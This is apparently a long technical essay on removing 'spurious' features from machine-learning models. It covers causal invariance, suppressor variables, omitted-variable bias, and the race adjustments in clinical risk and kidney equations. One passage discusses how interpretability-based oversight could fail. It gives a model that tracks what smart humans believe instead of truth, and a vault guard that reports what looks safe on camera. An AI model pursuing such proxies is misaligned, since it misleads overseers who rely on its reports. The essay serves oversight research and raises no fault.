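Researchers use the word "spurious" just as loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined why 287 papers called correlations spurious. In 44 per cent of the papers the reason was that the correlation would not generalize, in 36 per cent that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28 per cent that it was harmful, and in 18 per cent that a human would not use it. Some papers gave several of these reasons. Only 12 papers, or 4 per cent, relied on the statistical meaning, that the correlation is not causal. These categories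 overlap with the four claims but don't match them, and none covers whether the model needs the feature for something else.

A single definition can also mix these meanings. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes spurious features as nonessential, such as the background of a photograph, and then says they are called spurious because their correlations with the label tend to change. Whether a background is essential does not determine whether its correlation with the label will change.

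### Non-causal associations that last

Causal relations are supposed to be stable, but a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still help predict it in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models trained on all available features with models trained only on features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both on familiar data and in new settings. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to those that are causes also improved predictions in new settings. High blood pressure, for example, can result from diabetes, and it remains a useful sign of diabetes when the population changes.

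Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of these datasets. Many of the non-causal features had kept nearly the same relation to the outcome across settings, while several of the supposedly causal ones had changed the most, perhaps because of hidden confounders or mistakes in classifying them. The researchers then generated artificial data from

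$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the others, and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all the features won when $s$ stayed at 1, and the causal model won when $s$ became −1. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are unrelated, we can work out where the advantage changes hands. The full model's extra squared error is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ and the causal model's to $s^2$, so dropping $\mathbf{r}$ pays only once $s$ falls below one half. In this example, an overseer who correctly predicts that an association will weaken by a third should still keep the features.

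Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of a skin cancer symptom that has the same relation to the disease in two patient populations. A model that uses only the causes of the disease is safe but ignores this symptom. They prove, for linear models, that a few labelled cases from the new population can help choose between such models, but only if the models' errors differ enough. With $n$ labelled cases, no method can reliably pick the better of two models when their errors differ by much less than $1/n$. Causal knowledge is most useful when the change between populations is large, but the training data can't provide that knowledge. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that two causal models can fit the same data but imply different stable features.

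### The graph of the world and the graph of the model

The claim about causal links and the claim about what the model needs concern different graphs. In the world, a person's gender influences their job, and both influence the words of their biography. Inside the model, the words influence features, and the features influence the answer:

$$\text{gender} \to \text{job} \to \text{words} \leftarrow \text{gender} \qquad\qquad \text{words} \to \text{features} \to \text{answer}$$

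The word "ward" is an effect of the job in the first graph and a cause of the answer in the second. An overseer can learn which property of the text a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it, and can learn about the feature's role in the model's computation by measuring the effect of deleting it. She can't learn from either method how the property is related to the job.

Suppose an overseer reasons that being a woman does not make anyone a nurse, so the model's feature for female pronouns is unnecessary. To get from this premise about the world to a conclusion about the model, she must also assume that the feature only passes gender on to the answer. Call the pronoun feature $g$, and let $h$ be a feature for "the person described works as a nurse". The overseer wants to cut the direct path $g \to \text{answer}$. If the model also uses pronouns to determine whose job the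 text describes, there is a second path, $g \to h \to \text{answer}$, and setting $g$ to zero cuts both. Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a feature's influence on the answer as evidence that the property it represents is relevant to the task.

A single property in the world may also correspond to many places in the model. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that when image models learn spurious rules, the learning is spread across the whole network. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while late layers mostly lost information about the intended one. An overseer who deletes one feature named "background" may therefore leave much of the model's dependence on backgrounds in place, and no deletion can restore information about the object that later layers have discarded.

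### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks, who led the development of SHIFT, expects it to fail on a harder pair of classifiers. One classifies factual statements by whether they are true, and the other by whether smart humans think they are true. The two agree on every statement that people can reliably check, so no one can tell them apart by their answers to those statements. Marks thinks that finding the influential features should mostly go well but that judging them would fail completely, because an overseer may be unable to distinguish a feature for "true according to smart humans" from a feature for "true".

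This problem would remain even if every feature description were accurate as far as it went. People interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, and features for truth and for expert belief would activate together on statements that humans judge correctly. To tell them apart, an overseer would need false statements that experts believe, and she can't label those without knowing more than the experts do. The pronoun features were easier to interpret because many activated only on "she" and "her". If all the passages were about nurses, they couldn't rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks thinks that would be a strange hypothesis to take seriously. By contrast, truth and expert belief are both reasonable interpretations of a feature that activates on statements experts correctly believe.

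Marks proposes to understand features by their role in circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another to produce an answer. Two features might activate on the same passages but have different circuits. For example, one might draw on features that represent who believes a statement and how educated they are, while the other draws on facts about the subject. Marks leaves open whether a full catalogue of circuits would help in practice. The overseer would still have to interpret the features further upstream, and some of those may be just as ambiguous.

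He also suggests starting with tasks in which the unwanted computation is easier to recognize. A system that guards a vault might report whether the contents look safe on camera instead of whether they are safe. Its answer would always depend on features about cameras, which an overseer should be able to spot.

### When the label influences the text

An overseer who has deleted a feature may want to check that the model no longer depends on the property. The right check depends on the graph of the world. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a simple requirement. If $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been had an unwanted property $Z$ taken the value $z$, a robust classifier $f$ should satisfy

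$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

Nobody observes both versions of a real text, so the researchers worked out what the requirement implies for ordinary data. With $Y$ as the label, the main cases are

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y \quad\text{if the label influences the text}$$

$$f(X) \perp Z \quad\text{if the text influences the label and } Y, Z \text{ are confounded}$$

Biographies belong to the first case, because a person's job influences what the text contains. In an invented example, 90 of 100 nurses and 40 of 100 professors are women. A classifier that ignores gender and gets 90 per cent of each profession right will label 85 of the 130 women as nurses (65 per cent) and 15 of the 70 men (21 per cent). That gap is no sign of bias, because a larger share of the women are nurses. The overseer should compare the women and men who are actually nurses, and the classifier recognizes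 90 per cent of each group.

In the second case, a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and the text influences the votes. Suppose books get more cheerful reviews than other products and book buyers also vote "helpful" more often. Cheerfulness and votes are then correlated because of the type of product. A model that ignores cheerfulness should give cheerful and gloomy reviews the same average score. Comparing only reviews with equal votes would be a mistake, because votes are a collider, influenced by both the quality of the text and the type of product.

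Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT, a language model from 2018, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, the label was whether a product was clothing, which influences the text of its reviews. The penalty for the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty. In another, artificial test, the right penalty reduced the share of answers that changed with the unwanted property to 1.4 per cent. The wrong penalty reduced that share to 2.8 per cent at best, and strong versions of it badly damaged accuracy.

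A gender score of 50 per cent was ideal for SHIFT only because gender and job were unrelated in the test set, so a model that passed the check within each profession also passed the overall one. But among the 200 invented biographies, even a perfect classifier's answers would match gender 75 per cent of the time. An overseer who kept deleting features until the figure reached 50 per cent would destroy information about the job.

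The direction of causation isn't always clear either. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a reviewer may choose a rating and then write the text to match, or an annotator may read the text and then choose the rating. Even where the direction is clear, passing the check does not prove that a model satisfies the original requirement. The requirement can also be too strict. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, which readers find more helpful. A model that must be unaffected by enthusiasm has to ignore that extra length, even if it would predict helpfulness in every setting. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether such a dependence counts as spurious.

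### Necessary but not sufficient

Some features are unreliable by themselves but still necessary. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a film director's name with the word "not". Replacing "Spielberg" in a review doesn't change the review's sentiment. But "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and with "not" blanked out, a reader can't tell whether the two sentences contradict each other.

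Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. For a feature value $x_i$ and a label $y$,

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the feature would change the label in cases that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in cases that have neither. Spielberg's name has a low PN and a low PS. The word "not" has a high PN and a low PS, so a model should depend on it only in combination with other features.

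A feature can affect the label without being correlated with it. A simplified version of Eisenstein's example has four equally common kinds of review: "is great" and "isn't disappointing", which are positive, and "is disappointing" and "isn't great", which are negative. "Isn't" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, and so does "great". Neither word predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the label. An overseer who looks only at each feature's correlation with the label would call both irrelevant.

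Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing properties from the internal state of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To remove a property, they repeatedly found the direction in the internal state that best revealed it and projected that direction out. One property was an exclamation mark cue ("!!") that they had planted in the data, and removing it made no significant difference to accuracy. The other was the overlap in words between the two sentences, which usually signals that one follows from the other but can mislead. When they removed most of the information about overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on the examples they reported, in which overlap points to the wrong answer. The model apparently needed to register overlap to detect when it was misleading.

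Balancing the training data, by contrast, left word overlap about as easy to detect inside the model, with 91.5 per cent accuracy compared with 90.5 before. An overseer who finds such a feature in a repaired model therefore shouldn't conclude that the repair failed. The removal method was blunter than switching off individual autoencoder features, and current models handle negation far better than RoBERTa did. But they must still represent "not" somehow to use it. In a biography that reads "She is not a nurse but trains them", the right answer depends on a feature for negation, even though that feature has nothing to do with either profession.

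### A correct verdict can still make the model worse

Deleting a feature can increase a model's error even when the overseer is right that the feature has no effect on the label, adds no information and plays no part in computing the intended signal. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a single training example. The intended features are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The training example has $z = (1, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, and it contains no information about the coefficient of $z_2$.

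Many sets of weights fit one example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as it tends to in simple models. Without $s$, the weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 2 and 0. With $s$, the model can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, and the sum of squares falls from 4 to 2. Substituting the definition of $s$ gives

$$\hat y_{\text{without } s} = 2z_1 \qquad\qquad \hat y_{\text{with } s} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

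The true weight on $z_2$ is 2. The model without $s$ gives $z_2$ a weight of 0 and the model with $s$ in effect gives it a weight of $\alpha$, so their squared errors are $4z_2^2$ and $(\alpha-2)^2 z_2^2$. Deleting $s$ and refitting increases the error when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. If $\alpha$ is 2, the model with $s$ happens to be exactly right. If $\alpha$ is −1, deletion reduces the error from $9z_2^2$ to $4z_2^2$. Fixing $s$ at zero without refitting leaves $\hat y = z_1$, which is wrong even on the training example.

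The spurious feature $s$ acts as a guess about directions that the training data didn't cover. An overseer can't use the relation between $s$ and $y$ in the data to tell whether the guess is good. Khani and Liang prove that deleting $s$ can increase the error even if $s$ and $y$ depend on entirely separate intended features, or are independent in both the training and the test data.

Similar effects appeared in small neural networks trained to detect lipstick in about a thousand labelled photographs of celebrities, with earrings as the spurious feature. The table gives percentage accuracy for networks trained with and without the earrings label as an input.

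| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings | Without earrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised it by 26 points for people who wore only earrings. If the four groups had been equally common, with each group's measured accuracies unchanged, average accuracy would have risen from 73.3% to 77.6%. So whether the deletion succeeded depends on the population in which people will use the model and on how much they care about its worst errors.

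Khani and Liang removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", from a classifier of toxic comments. Accuracy fell from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent. Accuracy on harmless comments had differed by up to 20.5 points between terms, and this largest gap shrank to 1.8 points. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on the harmless ones and fell by 40 on the toxic ones. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, since a remark can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. Some of it came from bad labels, such as the toxic label that annotators gave the comment "username is gay".

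The loss is partly due to small samples. On a third dataset, of paired handwritten digits, it shrank as the number of training examples grew. Khani and Liang also recovered most of the loss on the photographs. They used the original model to label a large collection of unlabelled photographs, then trained a new model, without the earrings input, on those labels as well as the original ones. Overall accuracy returned to 83.2 per cent, and the group with only earrings kept nearly all of its gain.

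More recent work suggests that removing a spurious feature matters most when it is very strongly correlated with the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several methods of suppressing such features, though not deletion by an overseer, on test data in which the training correlation was reversed. For images of digits, the methods gave no substantial gain when up to 85 per cent of the training images with the spurious feature also had the label. At 95 per cent, most of them added about 5 to 10 points to a standard measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The gains on chest X-rays were less consistent.

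### Greater reliance on what remains

Deleting one spurious feature can also make a model depend more on another. In a second example from Khani and Liang, two spurious features are both equal to 1 in the only training case, and the model gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing one and refitting the model raises the other's weight to 1, because the remaining feature must contribute more to the prediction for the model to fit the data.

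They checked this on the photographs by comparing a network that used both hair colour and earrings with one that used only earrings. For each photograph, they set the earrings input to whichever value was worse for the network, then measured how far accuracy fell. It fell 15.4 points with hair colour available and 16.8 without it. Accuracy for people who wore only earrings, already the worst group, went from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent. The change is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

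*MiMu* (2025) found a related pattern in transformer image models by adding a spurious feature instead of removing one. Models that could use either the background or a watermark relied less on the background than models that had only the background. They performed better than those models but worse than models that had only the watermark, so deleting the watermark feature from a model with both and refitting it might well make it worse.

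Researchers have called this the Whac-a-Mole effect since 2023. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, it happens because real data contain several spurious features and any set of corrections deals with only some of them. An overseer who reviews a list of the most influential features has the same problem. If earrings are on the list but hair colour falls just below the cut-off, removing the earrings feature and refitting the model can shift weight to hair colour, which she had no chance to judge.

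## Deleting a feature that corrects another

Some features carry no information about the label but still improve a model's answers, because they cancel an error in another feature. Statisticians call them suppressors. Deleting a suppressor will damage the model even if an overseer has correctly determined that it responds to something unrelated to the task and has no correlation with the label.

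### Medical words and the length of a biography

Suppose a model scores how medical a person's job is, and call the true value $Y$. One feature, $A$, counts the medical words in the person's biography. The count rises with $Y$, but it also rises with the length of the biography, $D$, which has nothing to do with the job. A second feature, $B$, responds to length alone. If we measure everything as a deviation from its average, and let $Y$ and $D$ be independent with a variance of 1, then

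$$A = Y + D \qquad\qquad B = D \qquad\qquad A - B = Y$$

The best model subtracts $B$ from $A$ and makes no errors, although $B$ has zero correlation with $Y$. Deleting $B$ leaves $A$ as the prediction. Its error is $D$, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than giving every biography the average score. Refitting changes the weight on $A$ to $\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(A) = 1/2$, and the error becomes

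$$E\big[(Y - \tfrac{1}{2}A)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{4}\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\mathrm{Var}(D) = 0.5$$

Now suppose people start using the model on a website with no word limit, where the variance of length is 4 instead of 1.

| Model | Prediction | Error, original biographies | Error, lengths more varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | $A - B$ | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ deleted | $A$ | 1 | 4 |
| $B$ deleted, then refitted | $A/2$ | 0.5 | 1.25 |
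| Average score for everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the new website, the refitted model does worse than no model, while the original is still perfect. An overseer who deleted the length feature to make the model more robust would have made it less robust.

The length feature is useful because $A$ is a collider, a common effect of the job and the length. Among biographies with the same number of medical words, the longer ones belong to people whose jobs are less medical. When $A$ is held fixed, $Y$ equals a constant minus $B$, so the partial correlation between $B$ and $Y$ is −1. An analyst estimating a causal effect would want to avoid creating this correlation, but a predictor can use it. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring feature importance, describes suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

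SHIFT would show an overseer the length feature because it ranks features by how much deleting them changes the loss, and deleting $B$ raises the squared error by 1, half as much as deleting $A$. The overseer would then look at the passages that activate the feature, find that they come from long biographies on every subject, and call it irrelevant to the job. This follows from how the procedure works, but no one has reported this mistake from the biographies experiment.

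More training data would not reduce the errors in the table, which already assume unlimited data. The losses that Khani and Liang demonstrated, by contrast, come from small samples. They mention that removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy when the intended features are noisy, which was already known from earlier work. Even the best possible model then needs the spurious feature, and the count of medical words is noisy in this way.

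### Removing a property can increase the model's dependence on it

Deleting the feature for length also makes the answers depend on length, which would matter to an overseer concerned with fairness. The original output, $A - B$, is unrelated to length. Once $B$ is deleted, the output is $A$ or $A/2$, and either one has a correlation of 0.71 with length.

Suppose women describe the same work experience more modestly than men do, and a model for screening job applicants uses gender only to adjust for this. An employer who deletes the gender feature would lower the scores of women who are as experienced as the men. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a model may weight a protected attribute heavily only to remove variation related to that attribute from other variables. A large weight on gender is therefore weak evidence of discrimination. A better test is to compare the model's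 scores for equally qualified men and women before and after the deletion. In the Pythia experiment, the classifier's answers matched gender far less often after the overseers deleted the gender features, so those features can't have served mainly to correct others.

### Heartbeats in brain recordings

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began to interpret the weights of classifiers trained on brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, giving them equally large weights. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both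 channels contain the signal.

The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, the classifier must distinguish two mental states, and only the first channel differs between them on average. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. If the two states are equally common, the variances that Haufe and colleagues chose imply that the full classifier is wrong about 1 per cent of the time and the first channel alone about 7 per cent. Refitting the classifier to the first channel alone would not help, because it could only rescale the score, and the answer depends only on the score's sign.

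*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a similar hypothetical example from brain scans, in which one brain connection measures a person's mental ability minus their head motion, and another measures head motion alone. The perfect model adds the two with equal weights, which cancels out the head motion. An overseer looking for artefacts would probably delete the second connection first, because head motion is not a form of intelligence.

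Haufe and colleagues trace the confusion to two questions that people ask of the same model. One is how to extract the signal from the channels, and the model's weights $\mathbf{w}$ answer it. The other is which channels contain the signal. For a model with a single output, the answer to that is the activation pattern

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\Sigma_x \mathbf{w}}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x})}$$

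where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. For the biographies, the weights are 1 and −1, and the pattern is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so it correctly locates all the information about the job in $A$. (A feature with a large weight and a pattern near zero is a likely suppressor.) The formula applies to linear models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes up the same problem for non-linear ones.

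Haufe and colleagues worried about a surgeon who decides where to cut by looking at a classifier's weights. The surgeon needs to know where a brain function is located, so the pattern is the right guide, and the weights could lead the surgeon to remove the wrong tissue. An overseer is in nearly the reverse position. She is removing features from the classifier and needs to know which ones it can do without. If she went by the pattern, she would wrongly delete the length feature.

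### Explanation methods disagree about suppressors

Most tools that explain a model's answers give each feature an importance score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of these tools on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class of an image affected patches in the upper left and lower left corners, while a random disturbance affected the upper left and upper right. The right half of the image therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left corner. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers on them.

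Even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, several popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Some rated it well above the lower left corner, which contained only signal. The researchers measured how well each method ranked the informative pixels above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and the methods that shuffle one pixel's values at a time levelled off at about 0.6, while the activation pattern came close to 1.

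Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) followed up with *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, which derives the scores exactly for two features. Setting a suppressor's weight to zero raises the squared error whenever the suppressor's correlation $c$ with the noise in the other feature is not zero. If the informative feature has weight 1 and noise variance $s^2$, the increase is $c^2s^2$. A suppressor that correlates 0.5 with the noise thus removes a quarter of the noise variance. Model weights, shuffling, LIME, and SHAP in its usual forms give a suppressor some importance. The activation pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the training data give it none.

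Wilming and colleagues count a non-zero score for a suppressor as a failure, because people who hear that a feature is important usually assume that it is associated with the target. That is reasonable when someone uses the explanation to learn about a disease. But the judgement has to be reversed when someone is deciding whether to delete the feature, because the model will get worse without the suppressor, and only the scores from methods that fail the test indicate this.

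In a medical example from Wilming and colleagues, a blood marker rises with a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. To use invented numbers, suppose healthy women have a level of 10, healthy men have a level of 14, and the disease adds 2. Any single cut-off either flags every healthy man or misses every sick woman. A model that also uses the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose everyone correctly. Wilming and colleagues say that a doctor who sees sex among the important variables may wrongly infer that it affects the disease, or may know that it doesn't and wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy. The second doctor is more likely to delete the feature, despite being right that sex doesn't affect the disease.

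Wilming and colleagues say that the practical influence of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies a good deal between fields. They used artificial, linear data and deliberately included suppressors. In real data, a suppressor will rarely be completely uncorrelated with the label, which makes it harder to recognise but no less useful to the model.

### What the remaining features absorb

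Many features both predict the label and correlate with other features. If an overseer deletes one of these and refits the model, the others absorb part of its weight. To see how much, suppose the label depends on an intended signal $X$ and another variable $Z$:

$$Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad Z = \delta X + u$$

Here $\delta$ is the slope from a regression of $Z$ on $X$, and $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are uncorrelated with $X$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

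$$Y = (\beta + \gamma\delta)X + (\gamma u + \varepsilon)$$

The term in the second bracket is uncorrelated with $X$, so a regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone gives $X$ a weight of $\beta + \gamma\delta$. The extra $\gamma\delta$ is omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if $Z$ adds nothing to the prediction once the model has $X$, or if $Z$ is uncorrelated with $X$.

In the earlier wage example, the formula gives a refitted weight on schooling of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. In the medical words example, $\beta$ is 1, $\gamma$ is −1 and $\delta$ is 1/2, so the refitted weight on the word count is 1/2. The weight on schooling goes up, but the weight on the word count goes down because the model can no longer correct the count.

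When several features remain, refitting adds to each one's coefficient $\gamma$ times its slope in a regression of $Z$ on all of them. Features that each seem barely related to $Z$ can therefore restore most of it together. Suppose an overseer deletes a gender feature from a model with ten other features, each of which has a correlation of 0.3 with gender and none with one another. Each explains only 9 per cent of the variation in gender, but together they explain 90 per cent, so refitting can restore most of what she deleted. An overseer who judges features one at a time might well approve all ten.

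*Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* notes that leaving out relevant factors can distort a regression that tests for discrimination, but so can controlling for every available variable. The second problem is called included-variable bias. If a bank sets loan terms by postcode in order to avoid a minority, an analyst who controls for postcode will find no discrimination.

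### Training with a variable and then averaging it out

Insurers, lenders and public agencies face this problem when they may not base a decision on race, gender or age. If they just leave the variable out, postcodes and credit scores act as substitutes for it. The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes these proxy effects and, they argue, predicts better than a ban on the contentious variables. It estimates the model with the protected variable included, so that the other variables get the weights they deserve, and then averages over that variable when making predictions. In a linear model this means using

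$$\hat y = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma \bar z$$

for everyone, where $\bar z$ is the population average of the protected variable.

A hypothetical insurer shows the difference. Its customers are split equally between two groups, and 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second live in a certain district. A customer's expected cost is 100, plus 20 for living in the district, plus 50 for belonging to the second group. The table compares four ways of predicting this cost, and the last column gives the mean squared difference between predicted and expected cost.

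| Method | Prediction in the district | Prediction elsewhere | Average gap between groups | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use group and district | 120 or 170 | 100 or 150 | 62 | 0 |
| Drop group and refit | 160 | 110 | 30 | 400 |
| Include group, then average it out | 145 | 125 | 12 | 625 |
| Drop both | 135 | 135 | 0 | 1,025 |

Dropping the group and refitting makes the district seem to add 50 to the cost when it actually adds 20. The other 30 is omitted-variable bias, which makes the predicted cost too high for people in the first group who live in the district. Averaging the group out restores the true figure of 20. This is less accurate than dropping the group and refitting, because it gives up the information the district provides about group membership, but more accurate than dropping both variables. The remaining gap of 12 between the groups exists because more of the second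 group live in the district, which is more expensive.

In a linear model, Pope and Sydnor's method is the same as fixing the feature at its average without refitting, and refitting afterwards would undo it. The method also suits the employer discussed earlier, who may not use gender to screen applicants, because it gives every applicant the same value for gender. It needs a mix of cases that the biographies of male professors and female nurses lacked. Refitting worked well there because the overseers had also deleted most of the substitutes for gender.

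Fixing a feature at its average works badly when the feature is a suppressor. Doing this to the length feature left the medical-word model with an error of 1, twice the error after refitting. The length feature only corrects the word count, whereas the insurer's group variable adds its own amount to the prediction, and the policy forbids that amount. The overseer needs to know which of these roles a feature has before choosing between the two kinds of deletion, and a single feature may have both.

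Among other remedies for discrimination by proxy, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) similarly suggest that the law could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of nonsuspect variables. They expect this discrimination to grow as AI improves and data become more plentiful, which fits the example of the ten weakly related features.

### Race and recorded family history

The best-documented dispute about deleting a feature that may be correcting another is in medicine. Many formulas for estimating a patient's risk take race as an input, and hospitals and medical societies have been removing it. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a case in which removal could hurt Black patients. A family history of bowel cancer is a warning sign, but earlier studies found that White patients know their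 family history better than Black patients do and have more complete records. A record with no family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient, but a model without race has to treat it the same as a White patient's.

Zink and colleagues used data from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in twelve states of the south-eastern United States, most of whom had joined through community health centres. About 69 per cent were Black and the rest White. A family history of bowel cancer was on record for 5.9 per cent of the Black participants and 8.4 per cent of the White ones, although the Black participants were slightly more likely to develop it over the next ten years (1.5 per cent against 1.3). The researchers fitted two models of ten-year risk. Both used age, sex, screening history and habits such as smoking. The second also included race and let the weight on family history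 vary with it.

In the model without race, a recorded family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26. In the model with race, it multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants and left them almost unchanged for Black participants (1.02). The figure of 1.26 was therefore too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. Among people with no recorded family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer that White participants had.

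| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| Ranking accuracy, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Ranking accuracy, everyone | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who develops cancer than to a random person who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The gains are tiny, and the one for the whole sample narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect on who gets flagged is much larger. The model without race underestimated the risk of Black participants and overestimated that of White participants, while the model with race was closer to the truth for both. If doctors offered screening to the half of patients with the higher predicted risk, deleting race would lower the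 Black share of that group by eight percentage points.

Incomplete records probably explain only part of this. Suppose family history was as common among Black participants as among White participants (8.4 per cent) and raised their odds by as much. Unrecorded cases would then make up less than 3 per cent of the Black participants with no recorded family history. They would raise that group's average risk by about 2 per cent, far less than the 38 per cent observed. They would also lower the apparent odds ratio for family history only from 1.74, the figure for White participants analysed separately, to about 1.71. Even a true rate of 20 per cent would lower it only to about 1.57, while the figure for Black participants analysed separately was 0.98.

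Some recorded family histories may therefore be wrong, family history may really predict less in this group, or something else may be involved. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher baseline risk to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. They found the same pattern after adjusting for income, education and insurance, and after changing how they coded family history and cancer. They conclude that under-reporting is an important contributor. Including race makes this model's predictions better calibrated, so the case for including it doesn't depend on that explanation. But anyone who wants to replace race with a more direct measure needs to know what race is correcting for.

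Race also predicts cancer in this model, so it is not a pure suppressor. It corrects the model through its interaction with family history, which changes how much family history counts. Averaging race out in the manner of Pope and Sydnor would lose this correction. Averaging the two weights on family history over the participants, on the log-odds scale, gives a single multiplier of about 1.2, nearly the same as in the model without race.

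### The kidney equation

The kidney-function equation is the main example on the other side. Doctors estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. According to *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021), the equation's developers added race after noticing that their estimates were consistently too low for Black patients. The correction raised a Black patient's estimate by about 16 per cent. The explanation offered was that Black Americans have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine. If so, race would play the same part as sex in the blood marker example, indicating which baseline to subtract.

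Critics objected to the evidence and to the results. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review from July 2025, calls the muscle explanation a conjecture and says that the correction made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. For example, the correction would raise an estimate of 18 to about 21, and patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* adds that fewer Black patients received suitable medicines and referrals to specialists.

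In July 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a joint task force. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force spent ten months comparing options for estimating kidney function on six criteria, including accuracy against measured function, consequences for care and how patient-centred each option was. The task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a 2021 equation refitted without race.

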